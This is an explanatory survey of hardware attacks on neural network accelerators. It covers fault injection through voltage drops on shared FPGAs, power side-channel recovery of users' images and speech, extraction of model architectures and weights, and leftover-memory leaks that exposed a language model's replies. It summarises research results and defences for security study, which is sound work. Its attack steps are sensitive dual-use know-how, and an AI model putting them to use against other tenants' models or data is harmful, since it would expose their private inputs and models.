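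These results are much more serious than a 14% loss of accuracy on handwritten digits, but the attack on ostrich images is not very precise. It made the network misclassify a large share of other images too, which an operator who checks accuracy regularly should notice. The attacker also could not choose which wrong label the network gave to an ostrich, since any wrong label counted as a success.

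A single duplicated package was enough to ruin MobileNetV2, and earlier research on memory faults had found that a single wrong bit could do the same. Rakin and colleagues suggest that larger networks resist better because they contain more redundancy. When they quadrupled the size of ResNet-20, a small classifier, the number of packages needed to make it fail on one class rose from 14 to 21. For VGG-11 it rose from 63 to 84. But size cannot fully explain resistance, because MobileNetV2 has 2.1 million weights and took one package to ruin completely, while the original ResNet-20 has 0.27 million and took 28.

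Keeping weights on the chip removes the transfer that the attack depends on, but protecting only some layers this way roughly doubles the attacker's work without stopping the attack. About 80% of the damaging packages in ResNet-20 belonged to its first two layers and its last one. When Rakin and colleagues assumed that the accelerator stored these three layers permanently on the chip, the search found other targets, and the number of packages rose from 14 to 29. Protecting some of VGG-11's critical layers raised its number from 63 to 141.

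### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

Boutros and colleagues tested a faster accelerator on a larger chip and got a very different result. Their victim ran MobileNet-V1, the predecessor of the network that a single package ruined, on an Intel Stratix 10 card and kept its weights on the chip. The attacker's circuits occupied a separate role, and some of them exploited clock gating, a common way to save power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip. Restarting a large idle area makes the current rise abruptly.

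The accelerator classified 50,000 ImageNet pictures at 540 MHz, the speed that the design software rated as safe. Even the strongest attacking circuit did not reduce its accuracy. Boutros and colleagues then ran the accelerator 18% faster, at about 637 MHz, and the attack still did not reduce its accuracy.

The faster clock shortens each cycle from 1.85 to 1.57 nanoseconds, an 18% increase in speed that would use up this chip's average safety margin of 13% before the attacker did anything. Either this accelerator had one of the larger margins, or some calculations went wrong and the network tolerated the errors. In both cases, a co-tenant would need a considerably stronger disturbance to do harm at the safe speed, and that might crash the card, as power-wasting circuits have done on other FPGAs.

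### Why the results differ

The boards are part of the explanation. *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Gerber, 2025) describes the power supply of the ZCU104, the board that Rakin and colleagues used. Its regulator switches about once every 1.25 microseconds, so a 50-nanosecond burst is usually over before the regulator can respond. Only the capacitors on the board and chip then limit the voltage drop. Different boards have different capacitors, and a large data-centre card may well have more of them than an evaluation board. None of these studies compared the boards directly.

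Gerber also tried an attack like Rakin and colleagues' on the same type of board. The target was a ready-made accelerator from Xilinx, the chip's manufacturer, running YOLOv3, a later version of YOLOv2. The attack never changed the network's outputs, but it crashed the whole system, and Gerber had to switch the board off and on again. The crash may have happened because the ZCU104 powers the FPGA logic and the chip's processor from the same 0.85-volt supply, so a voltage drop caused by one also affects the other.

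Gerber's experiment differed from the earlier one. Its power-wasting circuit used only 5% of the logic and switched on and off in a simple repeating pattern, without a sensor to time it or a search for damaging packages. The failure suggests that success depends on careful timing and targeting as well as a vulnerable board, but it does not refute the earlier result.

The clock margin also matters, but a circuit can fail even at a clock speed that passes the software's timing check. Luo and colleagues' isolated multipliers passed this check and still failed almost every time under the largest disturbance. Boutros and colleagues' victim survived a fast clock on a different chip, so the margin needed for safety evidently varies with the power supply.

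A network's size explains little about how much accuracy it loses to voltage drops. LeNet-5 is tiny and lost 14% of its accuracy after thousands of drops. MobileNet-V1 and MobileNetV2 are closely related, but one was unharmed while the other's accuracy collapsed.

That contrast most likely comes from where the weights were. Boutros and colleagues' accelerator moved no weights from memory after loading them, so the attacker had none to duplicate in transit. The attacker could still disturb arithmetic, but arithmetic faults also had fairly mild effects in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Rakin and colleagues were the only ones to corrupt weights in transit and the only ones to make a network fail completely. If this explanation is right, the three studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

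The other big difference is aim, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the first. Rakin and colleagues searched for the most damaging targets, while the other two studies disturbed the victim without knowing which calculations mattered. Randomly duplicating weights barely harmed VGG-11, and well-aimed arithmetic faults did great damage in Qiu and colleagues' GPU experiments. Running Rakin and colleagues' search against a Stratix 10 accelerator that fetches its weights from memory would show how much each factor contributes.

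### Newer attacks and larger models

Attackers have since gained better tools for disturbing the voltage. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) used a neural network as the power-wasting circuit. It behaves like an ordinary small classifier on most inputs, but certain inputs make so many of its wires switch at once that the supply voltage falls. The network passed the design software's checks and caused faults in an AES circuit and an adder on a ZCU104 and a PYNQ-Z2 board. Such a circuit makes the disturbance harder to prevent, but Xu and colleagues did not attack another neural network, so their results provide little evidence about whether an image classifier would tolerate it.

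In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) disturbed the final step of an image classifier on an FPGA, where the circuit compares the scores and picks the highest, because no later calculation can compensate for an error there. A single fault was enough to produce a targeted misclassification, which neither Luo and colleagues nor Rakin and colleagues achieved. But Malik and colleagues disturbed the victim's clock signal instead of its voltage. Co-tenants normally have separate clock sources, so an attacker would have to reach the victim's clock or produce the same error with an extremely well-timed voltage drop.

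Large language models differ from these image networks in ways that could help an attacker. At 8 bits per weight, MobileNetV2 needs about 2 megabytes, which fits on a large FPGA chip. A language model with a billion weights needs a gigabyte, and many are far larger. Their accelerators therefore typically stream weights through memory controllers, as *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) explains. Rakin and colleagues attacked this kind of transfer. The 2026 paper also warns that small faults in an accelerator's control logic, which schedules the calculations, can spread through the computation and change the meaning of the generated text.

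Research on how well large models tolerate errors relies mostly on simulation. According to *DRIFT* (2026), the usual method is to flip random bits and measure how much the output degrades. *DRIFT* notes that researchers have done this for language models but rarely for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps.

In simulations of language models, the results vary strongly between components. *ReaLM* (2025) attributes this to normalisation, which rescales a list of values according to their overall size. One very large wrong value can therefore shrink all the correct values in the list. A small error in the same place may have no visible effect.

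Random bit flips are a reasonable model of ageing hardware but a poor guide to a deliberate attack, since 100 random faults barely affected VGG-11 and 77 chosen ones made it fail. VGG-11 was also the largest network in Rakin and colleagues' tests, with 132 million weights. An attacker targeting a language model would have to search through many times more packages, and each trial would take longer. However, the model would have to fetch nearly all of its weights from memory for every word it generated, which would give the attacker repeated chances to corrupt them.

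## Recovering users' inputs from power measurements

A co-tenant with a delay sensor can also try to recover the images that a neural network processes, without disturbing anything. Encrypting the images in transit does not prevent this, because the accelerator draws current from the shared power supply as it processes the decrypted pixels.

### Why the first layer leaks most

The first layer multiplies the raw pixels by weights. Later layers work on the first layer's outputs, each of which mixes several pixels, so their power use depends much less directly on the picture.

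The order in which an accelerator processes pixels also helps the attacker. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a common design called a line buffer, which takes in one new pixel per clock cycle, row by row. Each cycle in a power trace therefore corresponds to a known position in the picture. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the attacker can arrange 784 readings in a grid to get a rough copy of the image.

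### Hamming weight and brightness

A greyscale pixel is usually an 8-bit number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Multiplying by a pixel with many 1 bits tends to cause more switching, which draws more current, lowers the shared voltage and so reduces the sensor's count. The count therefore depends on the pixel's Hamming weight:

HW(v) = v₇ + v₆ + … + v₁ + v₀

Here v₇ to v₀ are the eight bits of the pixel value v. The values 127 (01111111 in binary) and 128 (10000000) are greys that a person could not tell apart, but their Hamming weights are 7 and 1. The sensor's reading for 127 is therefore similar to its reading for white, which has a Hamming weight of 8, and its reading for 128 is similar to that for black, which has a Hamming weight of 0.

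This is still a simplification, because wires use power when they switch between 0 and 1. Etim and colleagues note that the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between one value and the next, describes the leak more generally. For example, going from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits.

High-contrast pictures are the easiest to recover because pure black and pure white differ as much as possible in both brightness and Hamming weight. The readings from a photograph full of mid-greys can look very different from the original.

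An attacker who wants only the picture's class may not need the picture itself. A classifier trained on Hamming weights might identify the class from an image that a person can't recognize. An attacker can also use a generative network to turn a poor recovery into a convincing picture, but some of the detail then comes from the network's training data and may not have been in the victim's image.

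### Handwritten digits

Moini and colleagues attacked a binarized neural network that classified MNIST digits. The network's weights were all +1 or −1, so its first layer only added and subtracted pixels. Wei and colleagues had already recovered the inputs of such a network in 2018, but they needed an oscilloscope attached to the board.

The attacker's sensor took one reading per clock cycle while the first of the layer's 64 grids of weights passed over the picture. The victim processed the same picture thousands of times, and the attacker averaged the readings. After filtering out slow drifts in the voltage, the attacker used a threshold to mark each pixel as background or part of the digit. The attacker did not need to know the weights.

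Moini and colleagues scored the results by normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and around 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.79 on a ZCU104 board and 0.72 on an Amazon F1 machine. The F1 chip consists of three dies, and the score fell to 0.55 when the sensor and the victim were on different dies. The F1 runs used 6,000 repetitions, but the digit was recognisable after about 200 on the ZCU104.

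Moini and colleagues loaded both the attacking and victim circuits on F1, because Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time. Their result is good evidence that the signal can be read on data-centre hardware while Amazon's shell is running, but it does not show that one customer could have attacked another there.

The researchers also tested how much the attack depends on MNIST's perfectly black backgrounds. Changing the background value from 0 to 1, a difference invisible to the eye, lowered the score on the ZCU104 from 0.82 to 0.62. A much lighter background of 50 lowered it slightly less, to 0.66, so brightness alone cannot explain the drop. The digit remained recognisable in each case.

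The repetitions do not have to be identical. Moini and colleagues made 6,000 copies of a digit and randomly flipped the lowest bit of some pixels to imitate camera noise. When each pixel's lowest bit had a 40% chance of being flipped, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. A fixed surveillance camera pointed at a still scene might therefore give an attacker enough repetitions.

Images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures, were harder to recover. The recovered images showed the outlines of coats and dresses but not their textures. An attacker may be able to strengthen a weak signal, since on another test board, switching on 50,000 ring oscillators elsewhere on the board made the recovered digits clearer.

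### Training a network to read the traces

Power2Picture, a 2023 attack by Huegle, Gotthard and colleagues, can recover an input from a single power trace, as Meyers notes in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*. This removes the need for a user to send the same image thousands of times, which few users do. Meyers (2026) reproduces the attack in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*.

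The attacker first runs a copy of the victim's accelerator on their own board, feeds it known images and records power traces. They use the pairs of images and traces to train a generator, a neural network that takes a trace and outputs a picture. Its training penalises errors in pixel values and in the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps edges sharp. The attacker then applies the generator to traces from the victim's board.

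The victim was a complete LeNet accelerator built with FINN, a public design framework, and running at 50 MHz. Huegle and colleagues recompiled the design for the victim's board, which changed the circuit's layout, and tested on 10,000 images that were not used to train the generator. They measured success by how often a classifier assigned the correct label to the recovered images. The ranges in the table come from two ways of training the generator.

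| Images | Victim's board | Conditions | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PYNQ-Z1 | 25 °C | 98.7% | 95.0–96.4% |
| MNIST | PYNQ-Z1 | 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.2–94.6% |
| MNIST | PYNQ-Z1 | Victim has different weights | 98.9% | 92.8–92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PYNQ-Z1 | 25 °C | 88.0% | 53.0–65.0% |
| MNIST | ZCU104 | Trained on another board | 98.9% | 49.8–55.1% |
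| MNIST | ZCU104 | Trained on the same board | 98.9% | 67.2–73.0% |

Heat and unfamiliar weights had little effect on the attack, but it did much worse on the larger ZCU104 board. Huegle and colleagues suspect that the voltage varies less on that board. The attack may therefore also do poorly on data-centre cards, which are larger still.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how closely the recovered images match the originals. A generator that identified only the digit from the trace, such as a 4, and then produced a typical 4 would score well on this test. The recovered digits do resemble the originals in shape and position, with an average structural similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, but the average for clothing was only 0.38.

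*Talking Traces* (2026), a later attack that Meyers also reproduces, gives a better idea of how much a generator relies on its training. Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori recovered one-second recordings of 35 spoken words as spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequencies over time. A speech recogniser identified 81.0% of the words recovered from a PYNQ-Z2 board, compared with 92.2% of the originals. A diffusion model that sharpened the spectrograms accounted for about five percentage points of the 81.0%.

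In a further test, Reibold and colleagues left five words at a time out of the attacker's training and then tested on all 35. Accuracy averaged 74.4%. If accuracy on the familiar words was unchanged, the recogniser identified only about a third of the omitted words, compared with 3% expected from guessing. The traces therefore carry information about words the generator was not trained on, but much of the attack's success depends on training with the words to be recovered.

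### Colour photographs

Etim and colleagues produced the first colour reconstructions of ImageNet-sized pictures from an on-chip sensor. Their victim processed three-channel colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit has.

Etim and colleagues tested six versions of the attack on five photographs. In four versions, the accelerator processes red, green and blue at the same time, so the attacker recovers only a grey image and uses a neural network to add colour. The other two assume the accelerator processes the colours one after another, which lets the attacker record each separately. All six assume the power readings follow pixel brightness. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic and treat the results as a best case.

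One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = −20 × log₁₀(RMSE)

The reconstructed images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error (RMSE) per pixel of about 19% of the full brightness range. Their structural similarity averaged 0.420.

Some of that error is unavoidable because the first layer produces only 222 by 222 values and the original photographs were larger. Etim and colleagues measured the effect of resizing alone by shrinking the originals to that size and enlarging them again, which gave 28.25 decibels and a similarity of 0.781. The 28.25 decibels correspond to an error of about 4%, so most of the attack's error came from other sources.

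The added colour made the pictures more convincing but no more accurate. On average, it lowered the PSNR by 0.04 decibels and left the similarity unchanged. Only the versions that recorded each colour separately recovered any real colour.

Simple test patterns show what the sensor could resolve. Large black and white blocks came out clearly, but finer checkerboards were distorted, and smooth gradients turned into bands of grey.

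### Recognising the class

Etim and colleagues' other attack uses Hamming weights to try to identify only the input image's class. They replaced every pixel in the ImageNet training set with its Hamming weight, multiplied by 31 to stretch the range from 0–8 to 0–248, and trained five classifiers on the results.

They first tested these classifiers in software, on 50,000 images with exact Hamming weights. The best, ConvNeXt, chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 74.2% of the images, and the worst, MobileNetV3, for 58.6%. The standard versions of these two networks scored 84.1% and 74.1% on the ordinary photographs. So Hamming weights preserve most of the information needed to classify an image, if the attacker can measure them accurately.

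The hardware results were much weaker than the software results. Etim and colleagues recovered nine images with the sensor, six with high contrast and three with low contrast. Each high-contrast image was recognised by at least one classifier, but an attacker would not know which classifier was right. No classifier recognised any of the low-contrast images. The best classifier got four of the nine right, and ConvNeXt, which had done best in software, got two.

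### How favourable the conditions were

Even these results came from a setup that strongly favoured the attacker:

- The victim ran one filter of the first layer, with no other layers active. VGG-19's first layer has 64 filters.
- Its clock ran at 25 MHz, whereas Etim and colleagues put real cloud accelerators at 100 to 300 MHz.
- They amplified the victim's power signal to make it easier to measure.
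- The sensor took about a million readings for each half of an image, or roughly 42 per output value. The victim had to process the identical image again for the other half.
- The attacker knew the network's architecture and how the circuit scheduled its work, and could tell when each inference began.
- There were no other tenants on the chip.

The least serious limitation is the recording time of about 33 minutes per image. The delay came from a slow connection between the board and the computer, and a faster link would remove most of it.

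The victim's slow clock is harder to dismiss as a limitation. Etim and colleagues' sensor took a reading every 20 nanoseconds. An accelerator that ran at 250 MHz and took in one pixel per cycle would process five pixels between readings. Faster sensors exist, but nobody has shown that they would be enough to recover photographs. Etim and colleagues call slowing the victim standard practice and say that Moini and colleagues used clocks of 1 to 5 MHz. But Moini and colleagues themselves list 50 to 120 MHz, with 120 MHz on F1, so recovering digits, at least, does not require such a slow victim.

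Power2Picture also partly answers the objection about isolated layers, because its victim ran a whole network with several layers working at once. But that network was tiny, its inputs were simple, and the experiment took its starting signal directly from the accelerator. A real attacker would have to detect the start from the voltage or other shared activity. No experiment has recovered a detailed photograph from a complete accelerator at normal speed.

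### A defence that the attacker can learn

Etim and colleagues also tried to protect the images by using a fixed table to replace each pixel value before the accelerator processes it. Each replacement must have a different Hamming weight from the original value and be within a set limit of 30, 60 or 90 brightness levels of it.

Among the permitted values, their rule favours those that change brightness most per bit of change in Hamming weight. With the 30-level limit, it changes brightness by 29 levels on average but Hamming weight by only one. The victim's classifier depends on brightness and the attacker's on Hamming weight, so the defence mostly harms the victim. The accuracy of the victim's VGG-19 fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while an attacker's network of the same type fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%.

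The 90-level limit hurt the attackers more, but they could recover some of the loss by retraining. These results come from software tests with exact Hamming weights:

| Network | Victim, before and after defence | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, with defence | Attacker, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% → 2.4% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.7% → 23.5% | 59.3% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
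| ConvNeXt | 84.1% → 49.8% | 74.2% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

Retraining works because the table is the same for every image. An attacker who knows the table can apply it to their own labelled images and train a classifier on the results. The defence preserves each image's overall structure, so the classifier can still learn from the altered images.

A better rule could replace 128 with 127, which changes the Hamming weight by six and the brightness by one. Etim and colleagues calculate that, within the 30-level limit, such a rule would change the Hamming weight by 3.5 and the brightness by 15.6 levels on average. They have not tested it, and an attacker could presumably retrain against any fixed table of replacements. Choosing new replacements at random for each image would make that harder, but the victim would still have to classify altered images. Masking avoids this problem by splitting each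 value into random parts that still combine to give the correct result.

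## Recovering the model and the accelerator's design

An accelerator's power draw depends on the network it runs and the arrangement of its circuits, as well as on the user's input image. A co-tenant with a delay sensor may therefore learn something about the model too. Researchers often call this model theft, but the term covers several secrets that differ greatly in value and in how much of each researchers have recovered.

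### Architecture, weights and circuit design

A network's architecture is its list of layers, including the type and size of each but not the weights. The circuit design determines how many multiplications the accelerator does at once, in what order it does them, and how many bits it uses for each number.

| Secret | Value to a competitor | Use in a further attack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Saves design work, but not training | Building a similar network on which to prepare adversarial inputs |
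| Weights | A working copy of the product | Searching offline for the most damaging faults |
| Circuit design | Saves the engineering work behind a fast accelerator | Knowing which calculation happens in which clock cycle |

Knowing the architecture can help an attacker more than the table suggests if the victim did not train its own weights. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, point out that a service may be running a well-known network with public weights. The attacker then only has to identify the network and download it.

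Weights are usually the last of these secrets an attacker can reach. To infer a weight from a power trace, the attacker has to know which multiplication the accelerator was doing at a given moment, which depends on both the architecture and the circuit design. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) write in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* that most attacks on weights assume the attacker already knows the circuit design.

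### Telling layers apart

In Luo and colleagues' attack on LeNet-5, changes in the power level showed where one layer ended and the next began. The time between two such changes also indicates how much work the layer involves. For a convolution that moves its grid of weights one pixel at a time, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues' formulas reduce to:

positions = (input width − grid width + 1) × (input height − grid height + 1)

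multiplications = grid width × grid height × positions

Suppose the input is 28 by 28 pixels and the attacker is deciding between a 3-by-3 grid and a 5-by-5 grid. The smaller grid has 676 positions and needs 6,084 multiplications, while the larger has 576 positions and needs 14,400. If the accelerator does one multiplication every 10 nanoseconds, the layer takes about 61 microseconds with the smaller grid and 144 with the larger. An attacker who measures 144 microseconds can rule out the 3-by-3 grid. A pooling layer could take as long, but the voltage would fluctuate much less.

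The calculation works only if the attacker knows how many multiplications the circuit does at once, because a layer with four grids takes as long on a circuit with four multipliers as a layer with one grid takes on a circuit with one multiplier.

Even layers that need the same amount of work can leave different traces. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues ran a 3-by-4 grid and a 4-by-3 grid over the same input on a ZCU104 board. Both need 7,800 multiplications, but their electromagnetic traces differed. They measured the traces with a probe beside the chip, and an on-chip voltage sensor might not pick up such a subtle difference.

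Measurements often fit several possible network structures. With physical access to an accelerator, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) used its pattern of memory accesses to narrow the structure of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 24 candidates, as Weerasena and Mishra (2023) note in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*. Attackers usually narrow the list further by assuming that the victim network follows common practice, for example that its grids are square and move one or two pixels at a time. This assumption is sensible for a standard network but may fail for original designs, which are the most worth stealing.

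### Attacks on FPGA accelerators

Two studies from 2021 recovered architectures remotely, using sensors on the same chip as the victim. *Stealing Neural Network Structure Through Remote FPGA Side-Channel Analysis*, by Zhang and colleagues, targeted the sequence of layers and their settings. According to Lomet and colleagues, the method reduces each power trace to a set of statistical features, which a classifier uses to identify parts of the network.

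Tian, Moini and colleagues attacked the open-source Versatile Tensor Accelerator in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. Lomet and colleagues list the attack among those that reveal both the type of accelerator and the network's layers. This accelerator is a good target because it processes layers one after another, so their power signals do not overlap. Neither study recovered the network's weights.

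Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, recovered weights, but they needed physical access to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They attacked AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit, a commercial accelerator core. AMD encrypts the core's design files, but this does not change what the circuit emits while it runs. The core ran at 320 MHz, whereas several earlier attacks on weights in FPGAs had targeted circuits running at about 25 MHz.

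Gongye and colleagues worked out how the core divides its input, which calculations it does in parallel and which parts of the circuit handle them. They then identified the network's layers and extracted 8-bit weights. The attacker had to be able to choose the inputs.

A co-tenant could not hold a probe over a chip in someone else's data centre, but the core is a commercial product, so an attacker could study its circuit design on their own board and use the results in a remote attack. Etim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an attacker could obtain the scheduling details needed to recover photographs with their method.

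Lomet and colleagues tested whether an on-chip sensor could directly reveal a circuit's design. They built a five-layer digit classifier on a PYNQ-Z2 board using FINN, the framework that Power2Picture also used for its victim accelerator. FINN produces dataflow accelerators, in which all the layers work at once on different inputs, so their power signals mix. They made eight versions, with four levels of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, and recorded 800 traces of each with a time-to-digital converter.

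Each trace contained about 129,000 readings and covered 1.3 milliseconds. Lomet and colleagues reduced each trace to 40 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

From a single new trace, the classifier identified the level of parallelism 99.7% of the time and the number of bits 93.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% and 50% of the time, respectively. Averaging four traces raised the combined accuracy to 99.96%, and the analysis took less than a second.

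These impressive figures come from a narrow test. The attacker already knew which network the victim ran and had trained the classifier on traces of the same eight accelerators. The sensor also shared the victim's clock, and recording began when the accelerator started, although the researchers discarded the first part of each trace. An attacker facing an unknown network would have to prepare for many more possibilities.

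### What a co-tenant can learn on a GPU

Researchers have been recovering model architectures from shared GPUs for several years. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an earlier attack, *Leaky DNN*, that inferred the types and order of a model's layers from delays when a GPU switched between customers' tasks. That attack relied on performance counters that ordinary users often can no longer access.

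In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) instead used the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's monitoring software gives to ordinary users. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an Nvidia A40 data-centre GPU. A transformer has repeated layers, each with several attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another.

The attacker took seven readings a second for two minutes, which is far too slow to show individual multiplications but enough to show the overall pattern of power use. In a test with nine custom transformers, a classifier always identified the number of attention heads correctly. Given that number, it identified the number of layers with 96% to 100% accuracy. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran other programs on the GPU to imitate other tenants, they could still usually tell which family a public language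 model belonged to.

The researchers then used the recovered architecture to build a substitute for a public translation model, and its translations were very similar to the original's. However, they did not compare it with a substitute that had the wrong architecture. Two translation models trained well on similar text would produce similar translations anyway, so it is unclear how much the stolen information helped. Nvidia responded that operators should disable these readings on partitioned GPUs, which would remove the signal.

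*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a newer attack that uses timing instead of power readings. The target was Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, with the attacker and victim on separate partitions of the GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but it counts these accesses. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves data from that region into the GPU's own memory. The attacker triggers many of these moves and times them. Because both tenants share the driver, the moves take longer when the victim is keeping it busy.

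A classifier identified which of 20 known language models the victim was running with about 94% accuracy, using 48 seconds of timings. Nazaraliyev and colleagues then trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, where it was 72% accurate, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This second classifier relied mainly on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker who arrived after the service had started might identify models less accurately.

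Identifying a known model is easier than working out the structure of an unfamiliar one, and the attack did not recover any weights. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the leak a security issue because the information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. *CloakLM* (2026) makes a point similar to Nvidia's about coarseness: attacks that time traffic on shared connections inside a server can reveal a model's size or architecture but are much weaker than attacks that recover weights.

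### How much of the weights attackers have recovered

None of the FPGA studies above recovered weights with an on-chip sensor. *DeepSteal* (2021) comes closer to remote theft, but it relies on memory errors rather than power measurements. The attacker accesses memory repeatedly to cause errors in nearby cells, and infers some of the bits in a network's weights from those errors. The attacker then trains a substitute network that agrees with those bits.

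Attackers with physical access have recovered complete weights, but mostly in small numbers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found that most demonstrations covered a single 3-by-3 grid, or nine weights. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board. They placed a probe directly above the exposed chip and generally needed a few hundred thousand traces at most, compared with millions for the earlier attack *BarraCUDA* (2023). They isolated one weight at a time by zeroing the inputs to the other weights.

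Horvath and colleagues also aimed an antenna at an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was a metre away, behind glass. For this test, they assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and had to find the last one among 5,106 possible values. They tried this in three parts of the model's first layer, with two million traces. The correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This shows that some information about the weights leaks, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

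Repeating the attack for every weight would not be enough to recover a whole network, because errors accumulate. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs using the weights recovered from the first, so a mistake in one layer makes the next harder to recover.

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the weights of trained image classifiers. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the original and altered weights stayed above 0.9994. They put the best extraction accuracy so far at 99.75%, which would not be enough. An attacker with suitable data could repair the flawed copy by training it further, but that reduces the savings that made the theft worthwhile.

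Fine-tuned models may be more realistic targets. Many companies adapt a public language model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the public model would have to recover only the additional weights. The attacker still could not set individual inputs to zero, because a language model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

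### Copying a model through queries

An attacker can extract a model through ordinary queries without sharing hardware with it or knowing anything about the accelerator. The resulting copy imitates the original's behaviour but usually has different weights, which may not matter to a competitor. The provider can limit the number of queries or make the replies less informative, but neither defence would stop an attacker who measures power consumption.

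Queries can sometimes reveal actual weights too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted an embedding layer, which links words to the network's internal numbers, from OpenAI models using only the public interface. None of the remote hardware attacks described here has taken weights from a commercial language model. Queries are therefore the more practical way to copy a cloud service's model at present. Hardware leaks are more useful as an aid, since knowing the architecture makes it easier to train a good imitation.

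## Leaks between tenants who rent a whole device

Most of the FPGA attacks described so far require the attacker's circuit to run on the same chip as the victim's, at the same time. Amazon does not allow this, which is the most serious objection to research on shared FPGAs.

Customers who rent a whole FPGA still use the same chip and memory in turn, though, and may share a server's disks, power supply and internal links. Researchers have tested each of the following:

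| What customers share | What an attacker obtained | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on an FPGA card, in turn | Images and traces of a model | Research hardware |
| Local memory on a GPU, in rapid alternation | A language model's replies | A desktop GPU |
| Ageing transistors, in turn | An encryption key | Amazon F1 |
| The link between cards and server, at the same time | A neighbour's activity | Amazon F1 |
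| A server's power supply, at the same time | Deliberate signals only | Laboratory boards |

### Data left in memory

The memory chips on an FPGA card store each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away unless a controller keeps refreshing it. If the provider doesn't clear the memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read the previous one's data. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) reports this problem on AMD Alveo U280 cards in the Open Cloud Testbed, a public research cloud.

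*When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, Electronics For You's announcement of a talk by AMD engineer Bharadwaj Madabhushi, describes recovering identifiable images and references to a ResNet-50 model after a user had logged out. On a public testbed, some data remained readable about 20 minutes later. In another experiment, an attacker's circuit read a complete AES key from the FPGA's on-chip memory.

Data left in memory could expose inputs and weights without any statistical analysis. Providers can prevent this by erasing the data, and Amazon explicitly cleared the card memory on F1. Madabhushi's clean-up method erased up to 3 GB in under eight seconds.

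GPUs can have a similar problem in a much smaller memory. Each of a GPU's many compute units typically has 16 to 64 kilobytes of fast local memory. Programs from different users can take turns on the same GPU, and on some GPUs nothing reliably cleared the local memory between turns. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used this flaw to reconstruct the replies of a language model with seven billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. Each turn exposed about 5.5 MB, which added up to 181 MB per query.

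The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects fragments of the model's weights, matches them to a publicly available model and downloads it. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this matching would be straightforward.
2. The attacker looks for the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers that takes up only 4 kilobytes.
3. The attacker multiplies that list by the downloaded weights of the last layer to find the next piece of the reply.

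The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but still clearly revealed the reply. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced one of the victim program's multiplication routines with their own, which kept the whole list in local memory. They say a more complex attack would work without this change.

The attacker has to keep taking turns with the victim on the GPU during the conversation, so a customer who rents a whole GPU is not exposed in this way. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs like this, but they could not confirm it. Nvidia said its GPUs were unaffected.

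By February 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix. AMD was still investigating. One driver for AMD GPUs already erased local memory, but in a separate program, and an attacker's program could run first. A reliable fix has to erase the memory before any other program can run.

### Data recorded by ageing transistors

Erasing memory does not remove physical changes to the chip. When a transistor holds the same value for hours, charge builds up in its insulating layer and makes the transistor switch slightly more slowly. Engineers call this bias temperature instability.

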